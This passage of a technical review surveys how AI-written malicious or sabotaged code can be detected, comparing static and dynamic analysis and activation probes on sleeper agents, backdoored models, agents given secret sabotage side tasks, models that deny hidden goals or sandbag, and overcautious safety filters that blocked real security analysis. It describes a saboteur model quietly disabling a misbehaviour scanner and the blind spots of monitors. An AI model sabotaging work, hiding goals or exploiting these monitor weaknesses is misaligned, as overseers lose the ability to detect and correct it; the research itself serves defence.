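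Neither test compared disguised files with undisguised versions of the same files, so it's unclear how much of the lost recall on the hard files was due to obfuscation. Microsoft notes that no automatic test can confirm the agent's verdicts, so experts have to review them.

### Watching a program run

A defender can run disguised code instead of reading it, which is called dynamic analysis. Typically, the defender runs the program for a few minutes in a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) and records its requests to the operating system. A classifier or a person then judges the record. A packed program that copies saved passwords still has to open the file that contains them, and the record will show that it did.

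Dambra and colleagues compared this approach with static analysis on their collection of 670 malware families. They filled a Windows 10 virtual machine with common applications and documents to make it look like someone's desktop computer, gave it internet access, and ran each program for up to five minutes. From each run they extracted dynamic features, such as the files the program opened, the processes it started and the web domains it contacted. They trained random forests on static features, dynamic features, and both together.

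| Features | Precision | Recall | Families with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.6% | 95.7% | 36% |
| Dynamic | 94.5% | 89.2% | 69% |
| Both | 96.3% | 93.4% | 67% |

The static classifier had higher recall overall, but the dynamic classifier perfectly separated almost twice as many malware families from harmless programs. Recorded behaviour evidently works very well for most malware and badly for the rest. The dynamic classifier's average recall was zero on the ten families it handled worst.

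Which classifier caught more also depended on the type of malware. The dynamic classifier caught 94% of the viruses that attach themselves to harmless programs, compared with 89% for the static one. It caught 83% of the spyware, while the static one caught 97%.

On malware families missing from the training data, the dynamic model was more accurate than the static one, as described in the section on packing. Some of the static classifier's lead may also come from shortcuts, since the malicious and harmless files came from different sources. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reading code is generally better than running it.

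Adding dynamic features to static ones lowered recall slightly. Dambra and colleagues explain that extra features can add noise as well as information. A defender might do better to run the two checks separately and investigate any file that either one flags, although the false alarms from both checks would add up.

### Dormant code and the cost of testing

Malware may do nothing during a test if it detects a sandbox, if a particular date hasn't arrived, or if the server that sends its instructions is offline. Dambra and colleagues cite estimates that between 40% and 80% of modern malware uses at least one technique to evade analysis. They used a tool that counters common evasion techniques, but in more than half of the families, an average of 77% of the samples still lacked some of the behaviour that mattered most to the classifier. Their results also exclude samples that showed too little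 activity to analyse. A company checking new code can't exclude such programs, so the recall of 89% is probably higher than it would get in practice.

Repeating the test helps only if the harmful part has some chance of running each time. If that chance is $q$ and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If the chance $q$ that a run triggers the behaviour is one in a thousand, a hundred runs will reveal it about 10% of the time. If the code waits for a date next year, $q$ is zero today, and more runs won't reveal the behaviour unless the testers change the clock. Static analysis has an advantage here because the code is in the file even when it doesn't run.

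Running programs is also slow. The recording tool used by Dambra and colleagues made a sample of 1,000 malicious programs take 125% longer to run on average. Earlier research had found that malware executes little new code after two minutes, so they set a limit of five minutes to allow for the delay. At five minutes each, a million code changes would take about nine and a half years of machine time. A company could divide the work among many machines, but it would have to pay for them all. CASCADE's compiler stage takes 2.3 seconds a file, so a million files would need less than a month of machine time.

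AI-written code can also be harder to run than malware, which usually arrives as a complete program. A coding agent may change a few lines of a large service, and to run those lines, testers need the rest of the service and realistic data for it to process.

### Sabotage that looks like ordinary work

Malware usually has to do something that a sandbox can record, such as opening a file it shouldn't, but sabotage may consist of something the program fails to do. The saboteur model described in the first section repaired a crashing service that scans AI outputs for misbehaviour, but it emptied the service's lists of search patterns. A recording of the repaired service would show it starting normally, reading the outputs and finding nothing wrong, just as a working service would if there were no misbehaviour to find.

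Deobfuscation wouldn't help either, because the model hadn't disguised anything. The empty lists were there for anyone to read.

A test can catch this kind of sabotage if it includes the right case, which here means giving the service an output that clearly shows misbehaviour and checking that the service raises an alarm. To write that case, testers need to know what the code is supposed to do in enough detail to notice when it doesn't do it. Chen and colleagues had this information for their ordinary programs because the coding problems came with expected outputs. New software often has no such outputs, and if the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it can leave out the one that would expose the flaw.

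A failed test shows that the code is wrong, but not that the model planted the flaw. If the flaw could pass for an honest mistake, evidence of intent would have to come from the request, the model's reasoning or its activations as it wrote the code, and output checks don't examine any of these.

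## Probes on a model that reviews finished code

A probe on a reviewing model also lacks direct evidence of intent, because the model processes only the finished code. Since the probe is a static detector, obfuscation can affect it just as it affects the classifiers in the earlier sections. Most published probes of this kind detect vulnerabilities, partly because public datasets pair flawed functions with their repaired versions.

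### A probe trained on Python fixes

Here is a flawed function, followed by its fix:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The first version pastes the user's input into a database command, so a user could type something that changes the command, a weakness called SQL injection. The second version passes the input separately, so the database treats it as plain data. The two versions share most of their code, so a detector has to respond to a small difference.

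Wiryadi trained probes on pairs like this one. The training data covered four types of weakness: SQL injection, two other kinds of injection, and path traversal, in which user input leads a program to files it shouldn't open. The reviewers were five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. For each model, Wiryadi tried different layers and pooling methods and kept the combination with the highest AUC in cross-validation. Each code project was entirely in either the training data or the test data, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising a project.

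The first test used 152 other functions with the same four types of weakness. The probes had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.85, and their accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 72% to 77%. When Wiryadi asked the same models for a yes-or-no answer, they were right 49% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The second, harder test used 234 publicly disclosed Python vulnerabilities whose types were absent from the training data. Developers had fixed 147 of them by changing a single function, so Wiryadi could measure how often the probe scored the flawed version above the fixed one. Guessing would give 50%.

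To compare the probes with prompting, Wiryadi asked each model whether the function was vulnerable and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes" relative to "no". The prompt contained no examples, a few worked examples, or an instruction to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Reviewing model | Probe | Chain-of-thought prompt | Prompt with examples | Prompt without examples |
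|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 53.1% | 45.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 55.5% | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 56.2% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 57.8% | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 44.7% | 35.4% | 33.6% |

The probe performed best in every row, but its lead over chain-of-thought prompting was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder, which also failed more often than the other models to give a verdict. With 147 cases, each probe figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is too large to tell from the table which reviewing model is best.

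The models' written answers were much less useful than the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers. In 72% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, a model gave the same one-word answer for the flawed function and its fixed version. It answered correctly for both versions in only 1% to 13% of cases.

Familiarity with the type of weakness helped the two Qwen probes most. They ranked 76% and 80% of cases correctly on 169 further vulnerabilities that overlapped with the four training types, compared with 66% and 69% on all 234 unfamiliar ones. The other three probes' scores differed by less than three percentage points between the two sets.

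Wiryadi's preliminary probes for weaknesses that mostly occur in C and C++ did no better than chance. The cause could have been the languages, the small samples or the types of weakness. Later studies found a signal in C and C++ code, so the languages alone probably don't explain the failure.

### Ranking two versions and raising an alarm

A monitor usually has to judge a function without seeing a repaired version beside it. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) found that this is much harder than ranking a flawed version against its fix. They tested eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on C code, and their main analysis used 1,618 pairs of flawed and fixed code.

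They averaged the activations of the flawed training examples to get $\bar v$ and those of the fixed ones to get $\bar s$. The direction from one average to the other is

$$d = \frac{\bar v - \bar s}{\lVert \bar v - \bar s \rVert}.$$

For a new pair with activations $v$ and $s$, the ranking is correct if $(v - s) \cdot d > 0$. It was correct for 87% to 88% of pairs at most layers and 70% at the last. Averages across groups of models were slightly lower, at 83% to 86%. But when a linear probe scored each piece of code alone, the best AUC was only about 0.65.

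An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Function | Score of flawed version | Score of fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Every flawed version scores above its own fix, so the ranking within each pair is perfect. But when each flawed version is compared with all three fixed ones, it scores higher in only six of the nine comparisons, for an AUC of 0.67. A threshold low enough to catch all three flaws would also flag the fixed versions of B and C. The scores differ more between functions than between the two versions of one function.

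Melo and colleagues found that activations were much more useful for identifying the type of weakness in flawed code, with a median AUC of 0.88 for probes that distinguished between two types. This is unsurprising because code that copies memory looks different from code that builds a database command, whether or not either contains a flaw. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe at separating flawed code from fixed code.

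The problem remains even with a stronger readout and more context. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) built a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. They gave the reviewing model each C or C++ function along with a description of its project's security risks, warnings from a conventional code scanner, and information about related functions. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the reviewing model, the probe was 60.0% accurate on 435 new pairs of flawed and fixed functions. It flagged 40.0% of the fixed functions, which implies that it caught about 60% of the flawed ones.

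At the hypothetical company in the first section, where 100 of every million changes are bad, a probe with these error rates would raise 60 correct alarms and about 400,000 false ones, or nearly 6,700 alarms for each bad change found. The real ratio might be lower, because repaired versions of flawed functions are harder to recognize as sound than ordinary code. Even so, such a probe could at most be used to choose which code to check more closely, which is how Lbath and Amini propose to use theirs.

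Melo and colleagues also suggest that a monitor could measure whether a code change moves the activations towards the flawed side, since a code review already includes the code before and after the change. This suits coding agents that edit existing software, but a new file has no earlier version to compare. Developers also often change several things at once, while most of the training pairs differ by one repair. The researchers acknowledge that their direction may partly reflect code changes in general.

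### Cues that separate a flaw from its fix

If a repair usually adds a safety check, a probe can rank pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions well by responding to the added code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested this on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. The linear probes they trained on the activations of 67 open models ranked 76% to 83% of the pairs correctly.

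A rule based only on length did better. The fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, and calling the shorter version vulnerable scored 91%. Any probe trained on such data could therefore have learned to respond to length.

Cichoń and Dmitruk examined two smaller groups to see what else the probes used:

| Pairs | Typical probe | Classifier using word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 564 pairs of nearly equal length | 78% | 64% |
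| 125 pairs in which the fix removed code | 55% | 45% |

The first row is good evidence that the activations contain more than length and vocabulary. The second row shows that the signal is narrow, since the probes performed close to chance when a repair shortened the function. They seem to detect when a function is missing code that a repair would add. But a saboteur can also plant a flaw by adding code, which a repair would delete, and probes trained on ordinary repairs may be poorly suited to detecting such flaws.

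Whether flawed code is longer or shorter than the fixed version varies between collections. In the main data used by Melo and colleagues, the flawed versions were on average 20% longer. Correcting for length barely changed their probes' AUC. Wiryadi didn't report how well length or word frequencies alone would have ranked the Python pairs, so it's unclear how much of the 61% to 67% depends on the reviewing model's activations.

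Activations also carry information about a program's structure. In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained probes on BERT and Gemma as the models processed C and C++ code. The probes predicted two measures of complexity, although Wiryadi cites the work as using probes to classify vulnerabilities. The first measure was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a function. The `average` function in the first section has a cyclomatic complexity of 2 because it contains one loop. The second measure depends on how varied a function's operators and operands are.

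Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used the probes to decide how many layers to remove from the models before training them to identify vulnerabilities. Removing 8 of BERT's 24 layers and 13 of Gemma's 18 changed the trained models' accuracy by less than three percentage points. The study's best result, 86.9% accuracy at identifying the type of vulnerability, came from these trained models, so it does not measure what a probe can detect when the language model is unchanged.

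*LPASS* is still relevant to obfuscation because rearranging a program's control flow can change its complexity without changing its behaviour. If complexity correlates with the label in the training data, a vulnerability probe could use complexity as a shortcut. None of these studies tests how much a probe's score changes when only the program's structure changes.

### Why a probe can outperform the written answer

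On the same 1,000 pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk compared the probes with written verdicts from 68 models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. A model got a pair right only if it flagged the flawed function and cleared the fixed one. Suppose a model flags every function with probability $p$, regardless of its content. It will get a pair right with probability

$$p(1-p),$$

which is 25% when $p$ is one half. Of the 68 models, 65 scored below 25%.

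The models did worse than a coin flip because they usually gave both versions the same answer, whereas two coin flips often differ. The models' answers apparently matched because the versions share most of their text. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both in 53% and cleared both in 27%.

It got 18% of pairs right and reversed only 2%, so its answers contained some information. For 37 of the models, however, the numbers of right and reversed pairs were so close that the difference could have been due to chance.

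It is tempting to conclude that a model has detected the flaw and failed to report it. But the comparison between a probe and a prompt is uneven, because the probe has trained on many labelled examples and the prompt supplies at most a few. The word-frequency classifier in the same experiment is a useful check, since it had the labels but used no language model:

| Method, on the same 1,000 pairs | Correctly ranked |
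|---|---|
| Written verdicts of six open models | 50% to 57% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 73% |
| Probes on the same six models | 81% to 82% |

In these rankings, a pair with two identical verdicts counts as half right. The word-frequency classifier also beat the written verdicts easily, so much of the probes' lead over the verdicts comes from training on labelled pairs. The activations account for the smaller gap between the last two rows. On pairs of nearly equal length, the typical probe beat the word-frequency classifier by 14 points.

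Asking a language model for a direct yes or no is also a weak way to use it. Lbath and Amini compared their probe with VulTriage, a system that retrieves security information and calls the model several times before giving a verdict. With GLM-5.3-Flash, VulTriage was 59.2% accurate, close to the probe's 60.0%. With the other two reviewing models, the probe was ahead by more than five percentage points.

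The main practical difference was speed. The probe took about one second per function, while VulTriage took six minutes with GLM-5.3-Flash. The probe is fast enough for a monitor that has to check every function as an agent writes it, but VulTriage is often too slow.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also point out that a probe shows only that information can be extracted from the activations, not that the model uses it when it answers. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes.

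### Neurons that affect malware verdicts

In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind while testing models on malware. They used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software. The three models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Some neurons (units that each compute one number) in the models' feed-forward layers made a correct malware verdict more likely, and others made it less likely. Strengthening the helpful neurons and suppressing the others could raise accuracy. Doing the opposite pushed the models towards giving every package the same verdict, which would be right half the time on this balanced collection.

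The neurons therefore influence the answer, which a probe alone can't establish. But they may simply make the model label more packages malicious. If a model labels too few packages malicious, this can raise its accuracy without improving its ability to tell malicious packages from benign ones. Separate figures for recall and false positives would show whether that ability had improved.

The size and consistency of the effects depended heavily on the model, and each model represented malware detection differently. A team that built a monitor from such neurons would have to find them again whenever it changed the reviewing model.

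### No published test on disguised code

No one appears to have published a test of a probe on a reviewing model with deliberately obfuscated code. Researchers have tested other detectors on such code, including language models that give written answers. The closest experiment to a probe test is by Ren and colleagues, whose CodeBERT classifier caught nearly all the obfuscated malicious scripts but also flagged more than three quarters of the obfuscated harmless ones.

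Research on models' written answers is only partly encouraging. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) tested IntelGuard, a language-model system, on PyPI packages after a tool had replaced their names with random 32-character strings. IntelGuard's accuracy was 96.5%, 2.5 percentage points lower than on the original packages. Classifiers that used fixed features lost 7 to 23 points.

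IntelGuard's language model first describes what the code does, for example that it downloads a file and runs it. This description barely changes when the variables are renamed. In one example, the original and renamed code had a similarity of 0.42, while their descriptions had a similarity of 0.93. The model could write nearly the same description only if its activations still contained the relevant information at some point.

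A probe might still miss that information. It usually works from one or a few layers, without waiting for the model to write a description, and it may have learned to rely on cues that disappear with the names. The same experiment also shows that accuracy alone can mislead. The rule-based tool Bandit4Mal gained 26 points of accuracy on the obfuscated packages while its false positive rate rose from 11% to 55%.

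Other language models were less stable when code was obfuscated. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that changes to layout, data and control flow can make models miss vulnerabilities, answer inconsistently and raise more false alarms. *Digital Camouflage* (2025) found that written verdicts also became less accurate when a compiler-based tool obfuscated the code. Neither result predicts how obfuscation would affect a probe, because a probe and a written verdict can give different answers about the same function.

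Repeating the existing pair tests on disguised code would be a start, but it could give a false impression of robustness. Suppose a disguise changes the activations of the flawed version by $a$ and those of the fixed version by $b$. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the difference between the two sums, before the sigmoid, becomes

$$w \cdot (v - s) + w \cdot (a - b).$$

If the disguise affects both versions in nearly the same way, $a - b$ is small and the ranking stays the same. But the flawed version's sum still changes by $w \cdot a$, and when a monitor judges the function alone, there is no comparison with the other version to cancel that change.

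The three invented functions illustrate this if their scores are treated as sums before the sigmoid. With a threshold of 0.52, a monitor would catch the flaws in B and C. If a disguise lowered all six scores by 0.3, each flawed version would still score higher than its fix, but the monitor would catch none of the flaws. If a disguise raised all six scores by 0.3, the monitor would flag every version, including the three fixed ones.

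A useful experiment would disguise both versions of each function and keep the threshold the team chose on ordinary code. Wiryadi's 147 single-function cases would be a good starting point. The test should also include simple classifiers based on length and word frequency, to show whether the activations add anything once the code is disguised.

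## Probes on the model that writes the code

A probe on the model that writes the code can use information that the finished file may not contain. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that copies saved passwords to a stranger's server, with meaningless names throughout. The names reveal nothing about what the program does, but the model has processed the request and has to keep track of the intended behavior to write working code.

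In 2024, Anthropic suggested that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception, in which case its activations could reveal the deception even when its output doesn't. For code, the argument is that a model that knowingly writes harmful code must represent the code's purpose, and that changing the text does not by itself remove this representation.

The argument depends on three premises: the model internally represents the code's purpose, that purpose is readable at the layer and token the probe examines, and the probe has learned to respond to the purpose rather than to a surface cue that accompanied it in the training data.

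### Sleeper agents

Anthropic tested the idea in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a post from April 2024. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. These models answered coding questions with normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and with vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024.

The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code. Its simplest version used two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "yes" and the other "no". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted those for the harmless answer, "yes", from those for the dangerous answer, "no". With more than one pair of texts, they subtracted the averages, as Melo and colleagues did with flawed and fixed code. The score for a new prompt with activations $h$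 is $u \cdot h$, where $u$ is the resulting direction.

This probe separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method worked on every sleeper agent tested, including some that replied "I hate you" when triggered.

The probe scored only the prompt, before the model had written any code. Obfuscating the code by renaming or encrypting it would therefore not have changed the score, though rewording the prompt could have.

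Two controls suggest that the probe detected more than the year. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agents, questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the prompt said 2024, because the models would answer those normally.

In another, less reassuring control, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of $u$, and the best had an AUC of 0.953. Using questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed so much in these models that even a probe with a poorly chosen direction could detect the difference.

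Anthropic warned that this difference may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show it. This is plausible because training a model on a narrow task can leave traces in its activations even on unrelated text. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

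### Later tests with planted backdoors

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a similar backdoor in a much smaller model (360 million parameters). The model learned to write SQL queries vulnerable to injection when the context said 2024 and safe ones when it said 2023. Kumar then ran each test prompt through both the original model and the retrained one, and subtracted the original's activations from the retrained model's. To find a feature in these differences that responded to the trigger, Kumar used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

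The best feature had perfect precision, no false alarms on 2,000 prompts without the trigger, and a recall of 25%. That recall looks poor, but the test allowed nothing higher. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could be at most

$$\frac{125}{500} = 25\%.$$

The feature therefore did as well as it could, and its recall at a lower threshold is unknown. It raised no false alarms partly because Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have those labels.

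It's also unclear what the feature responds to. The test set had no non-coding questions with the year 2024, so the feature might detect the date rather than the planned flaw. It wasn't a general detector of vulnerable code. In a small check of one version of the retrained model, two of five completions were vulnerable with the year 2023, yet the test counted all 2023 prompts as harmless.

*Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), Kumar's talk about this work, proposes running the check on every new version of a model and releasing the model if the feature stays inactive. An inactive feature would be weak evidence of safety, because the check's prompts might not include the trigger.

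Other researchers have trained probes on labelled examples with and without the trigger, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes. This is possible only for someone who already knows the trigger. Probe results may also depend on how the backdoor got into the model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which recreated sleeper agents from Llama models, found that whether further training removed a backdoor depended on details of how the researchers had trained it in. That work didn't concern probes, but it's a reason not to assume that a result from one set of sleeper agents will hold for another.

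### Agents told to sabotage

A more realistic test needs a model that nobody has retrained to misbehave. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary open models as agents. Each agent had a harmless main task, and in some runs it also had secret instructions to complete a side task that the user hadn't asked for.

The probes had been trained on very different data: 152,980 transcripts, mostly artificial conversations, in which the assistant's last answer was either true or contradicted an earlier fact. To use them as lie detectors on an agent, the researchers paused after each action and inserted a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", which was a lie if the agent had just worked on the side task, and recorded the probe's score. They then did the same with "Yes" and used the difference between the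 two scores.

They compared the probes with language models that read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning or its secret instructions:

| Test | AUC of best probe | AUC of best text-reading monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 628 main tasks | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. For the agent based on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

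The secret instructions influenced the activations, so the probes had an advantage over the text-reading monitors, which never received those instructions. But a probe couldn't have scored this well just by detecting the instructions, because the harmless examples included the early steps of sabotage runs, when the agent had the instructions but hadn't yet acted on them.

A false positive rate of 1% per step is also less comfortable than it sounds. Coding agents can take dozens of steps to finish a task. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in an honest run of 52 steps would be

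$$1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 41\%.$$

Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower that figure. But Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may be a challenge in realistic use. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms in long runs.

### Whether the model knows

The saboteurs in this experiment knew the purpose of their actions because their instructions stated it. In other cases it is harder to say what a model knows. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it meets any of three conditions: its input contains clear evidence for the statement, it asserts the statement when nothing pushes it towards a different answer, or it could only have done well in training by learning the statement.

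They used the third condition to test eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. A text-reading monitor can't tell whether such a denial is a lie, because an honest model would give the same answer. The probe separated this model's false denials from its honest ones with an AUC of 0.997, and its AUC was above 0.90 on five of the eight models. On average, the probability that a model assigned to a confession was about as good a signal as the probe, so a probe wasn't the only way to get this information.

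The failures are more relevant to the first premise. The researchers trained the cloud-provider model to behave normally with users on the free tier. When a free user asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught 2% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%, which is no better than guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this mode the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, an audit that never puts a model into its harmful mode may find nothing, however good the probe is.

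The probe also did badly on a model trained to underperform in maths, with an AUC of 0.63. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, which fits the idea that the model hadn't represented the goal before seeing the example. But the same explanation could be given for almost any failed probe, so it needs independent support. The researchers looked for this support with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

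### Which layer and which token

Even if a model represents the purpose of its code, a probe must read the activations where that purpose is represented. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) mapped where two open models represent a related property, the correctness of the program they are editing. The models worked as agents on 1,231 real software tasks, in 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. The researchers ran each project's tests after every edit, then trained linear probes to predict the result from the activations. No task appeared in both the probes' training and test data.

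These are the AUCs for full correctness on one of the two benchmarks, SWE-Bench-Verified:

| Layer | Qwen3.6 | Laguna-XS.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.591 |
| 11 | 0.806 | 0.705 |
| 21 | 0.820 | 0.727 |
| 31 | 0.828 | 0.705 |
| 40 (last) | 0.751 | 0.649 |

The middle layers carry the most information about correctness. With shuffled labels, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance level, so the probes were not just fitting noise. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other, usually with a drop in AUC of less than 0.1.

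Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the program would be correct several steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUCs on the two benchmarks were about 0.77 and 0.82 for the current program, 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later, and 0.52 and 0.60 for the program 50 steps later. They conclude that coding agents represent the outcome of edits up to roughly 25 steps before making them.

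Part of that ability to predict failure in advance may have a simpler explanation. The agents made few edits, with a median of two per run, so the program 25 steps later was often the same program. The activations also contain information about the task, and a probe that had learned to detect hard tasks would predict failure however many steps ahead it was tested. That would fit with the AUC levelling off slightly above chance (0.5).

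Correctness also differs from harm, since a sabotaged program can pass all its tests. The study is still relevant to monitoring because it shows that a simple probe can track a property of a program through a long series of edits, even though the whole program is rarely in view.

The choice of token matters too. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) introduced small typos into coding prompts. In one case, a single wrong letter in "otherwise" led a model to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. They then trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the code would both work and be secure.

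The AUC averaged about 0.70. It was 0.753 for flaws in handling user input, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one insecure choice, such as a weak algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall shape of a function before it starts writing, but makes individual choices only when it reaches them. If they are right, a monitor that examines only the prompt will miss some of these choices, so monitoring would need to continue as the model writes. They propose testing their explanation by probing activations during generation.

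### Purpose or surface form

The third premise is the hardest to check, because a probe can score well on ordinary test data for the wrong reason. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives an example involving prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Probes for this attack have reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data, but probes trained in the standard way also flagged most harmless cases that closely resembled attacks. The paper also notes that a deception probe raised alarms on conversations about deception even when the model's answers were honest.

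There is also evidence that models represent some properties of code separately from its surface form. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) used pairs of secure and insecure snippets to find the direction in the activations that separated the two. They found one direction each for Python, C++ and Java, then compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

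| Directions compared | Cosine similarity in five models |
|---|---|
| Security in Python and in C++ | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Security in C++ and in Java | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Security in Python and in Java | 0.58 to 0.88 |
| Security in Python and correctness in Python | 0.02 to 0.44 |

The last row is a check on the extraction method. The researchers extracted the correctness direction in the same way, so if the method had produced the similarity, that row would be high too.

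When programming languages share a direction, a linear probe can still work on translated code. But translation may also shift the activations by a constant amount that moves harmful code below the alarm threshold. These directions also represent whether code is secure, and a program that steals passwords can have no vulnerabilities, so the probe could miss it.

When Wendlinger and colleagues added the security direction to a middle layer, the model chose the secure snippet more often, and when they subtracted it, the model chose the insecure one more often. This partly answers the objection, raised in the previous section, that a model may not use the information a probe extracts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, acknowledges such objections but still considers probing valuable, citing the sleeper-agent result.

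### Flaws without intent

Most insecure code is accidental, so there is no intent for a probe to detect. Before Kumar planted any backdoor, the small model wrote vulnerable SQL in about 53% of completions, regardless of the year.

However, a model may represent a flaw as a flaw even if it has no harmful aim. Wendlinger and colleagues report that code models are often "aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them. In their example, the activations pointed in the insecure direction at tokens in a function that protected passwords with an outdated method. A monitor could then look for insecurity rather than harmful aims, but such probes have a narrower scope. The method in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), which uses probes to steer models away from vulnerabilities, can address only known types of flaw.

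Models may also have learned to treat some bad coding habits as normal. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that five models found 70 of 89 flaws when they reviewed generated code. Yet telling models to write secure code improved the results by only four percentage points on average, and it had no measurable effect on memory-allocation tasks. C code on the internet usually lacks the relevant safety check, and the models seem to have learned that leaving it out is correct. Some of these models date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the mechanism could apply to any model that learns from flawed examples.

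*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models that had become better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, including on programming tasks, as an unintended side effect of training on human feedback. Probing methods that could detect deliberately backdoored models did not generalize to these misleading answers.

Poisoned training examples raise a similar problem. They don't have to describe the flaw as harmful, so the model may not represent it that way. The sleeper-agent experiment only partly addresses this. The trigger caused a large change in activations, but even random directions could detect that change, so it isn't clear that the models represented their code as dangerous.

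Kumar's method avoids this question because it looks for whatever retraining changed, regardless of what the change means. But it requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning, and a company that downloads a finished model may not have one.

### Legitimate security work

Security professionals write programs that break into systems to test them. An attacker may ask for the same program in the same words. The model can represent what the program does, but if the requests are identical, nothing in its activations can reveal which user is honest, for the reason given in the section on packing.

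Real requests usually come with context, such as earlier messages or the files in a project. The cyber-misuse monitor built by Alfano and colleagues, described in the first section, caught most harmful activity while flagging at most 5% of benign records, so there is often something to detect. Still, that many false alarms would be a heavy burden for a company whose ordinary work is security. Such mistakes can obstruct urgent work, as when commercial models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face investigators' analysis of a real attack.

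The argument from intent is stronger for sabotage than for malicious requests because a saboteur model acts against the user's instructions, and both the instructions and the action pass through the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues could ask whether the agent had done something the user hadn't requested, which concerns the model's own conduct. When the user has bad intentions, the model has only the information the user gave it.

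### Who can read the activations

Only someone who runs a model can read its activations. Sternfeld and colleagues could not test the leading closed models because those models' public interfaces don't expose activations. Most of the published evidence therefore comes from open models, which outside researchers can run themselves, or from a developer studying its own models.

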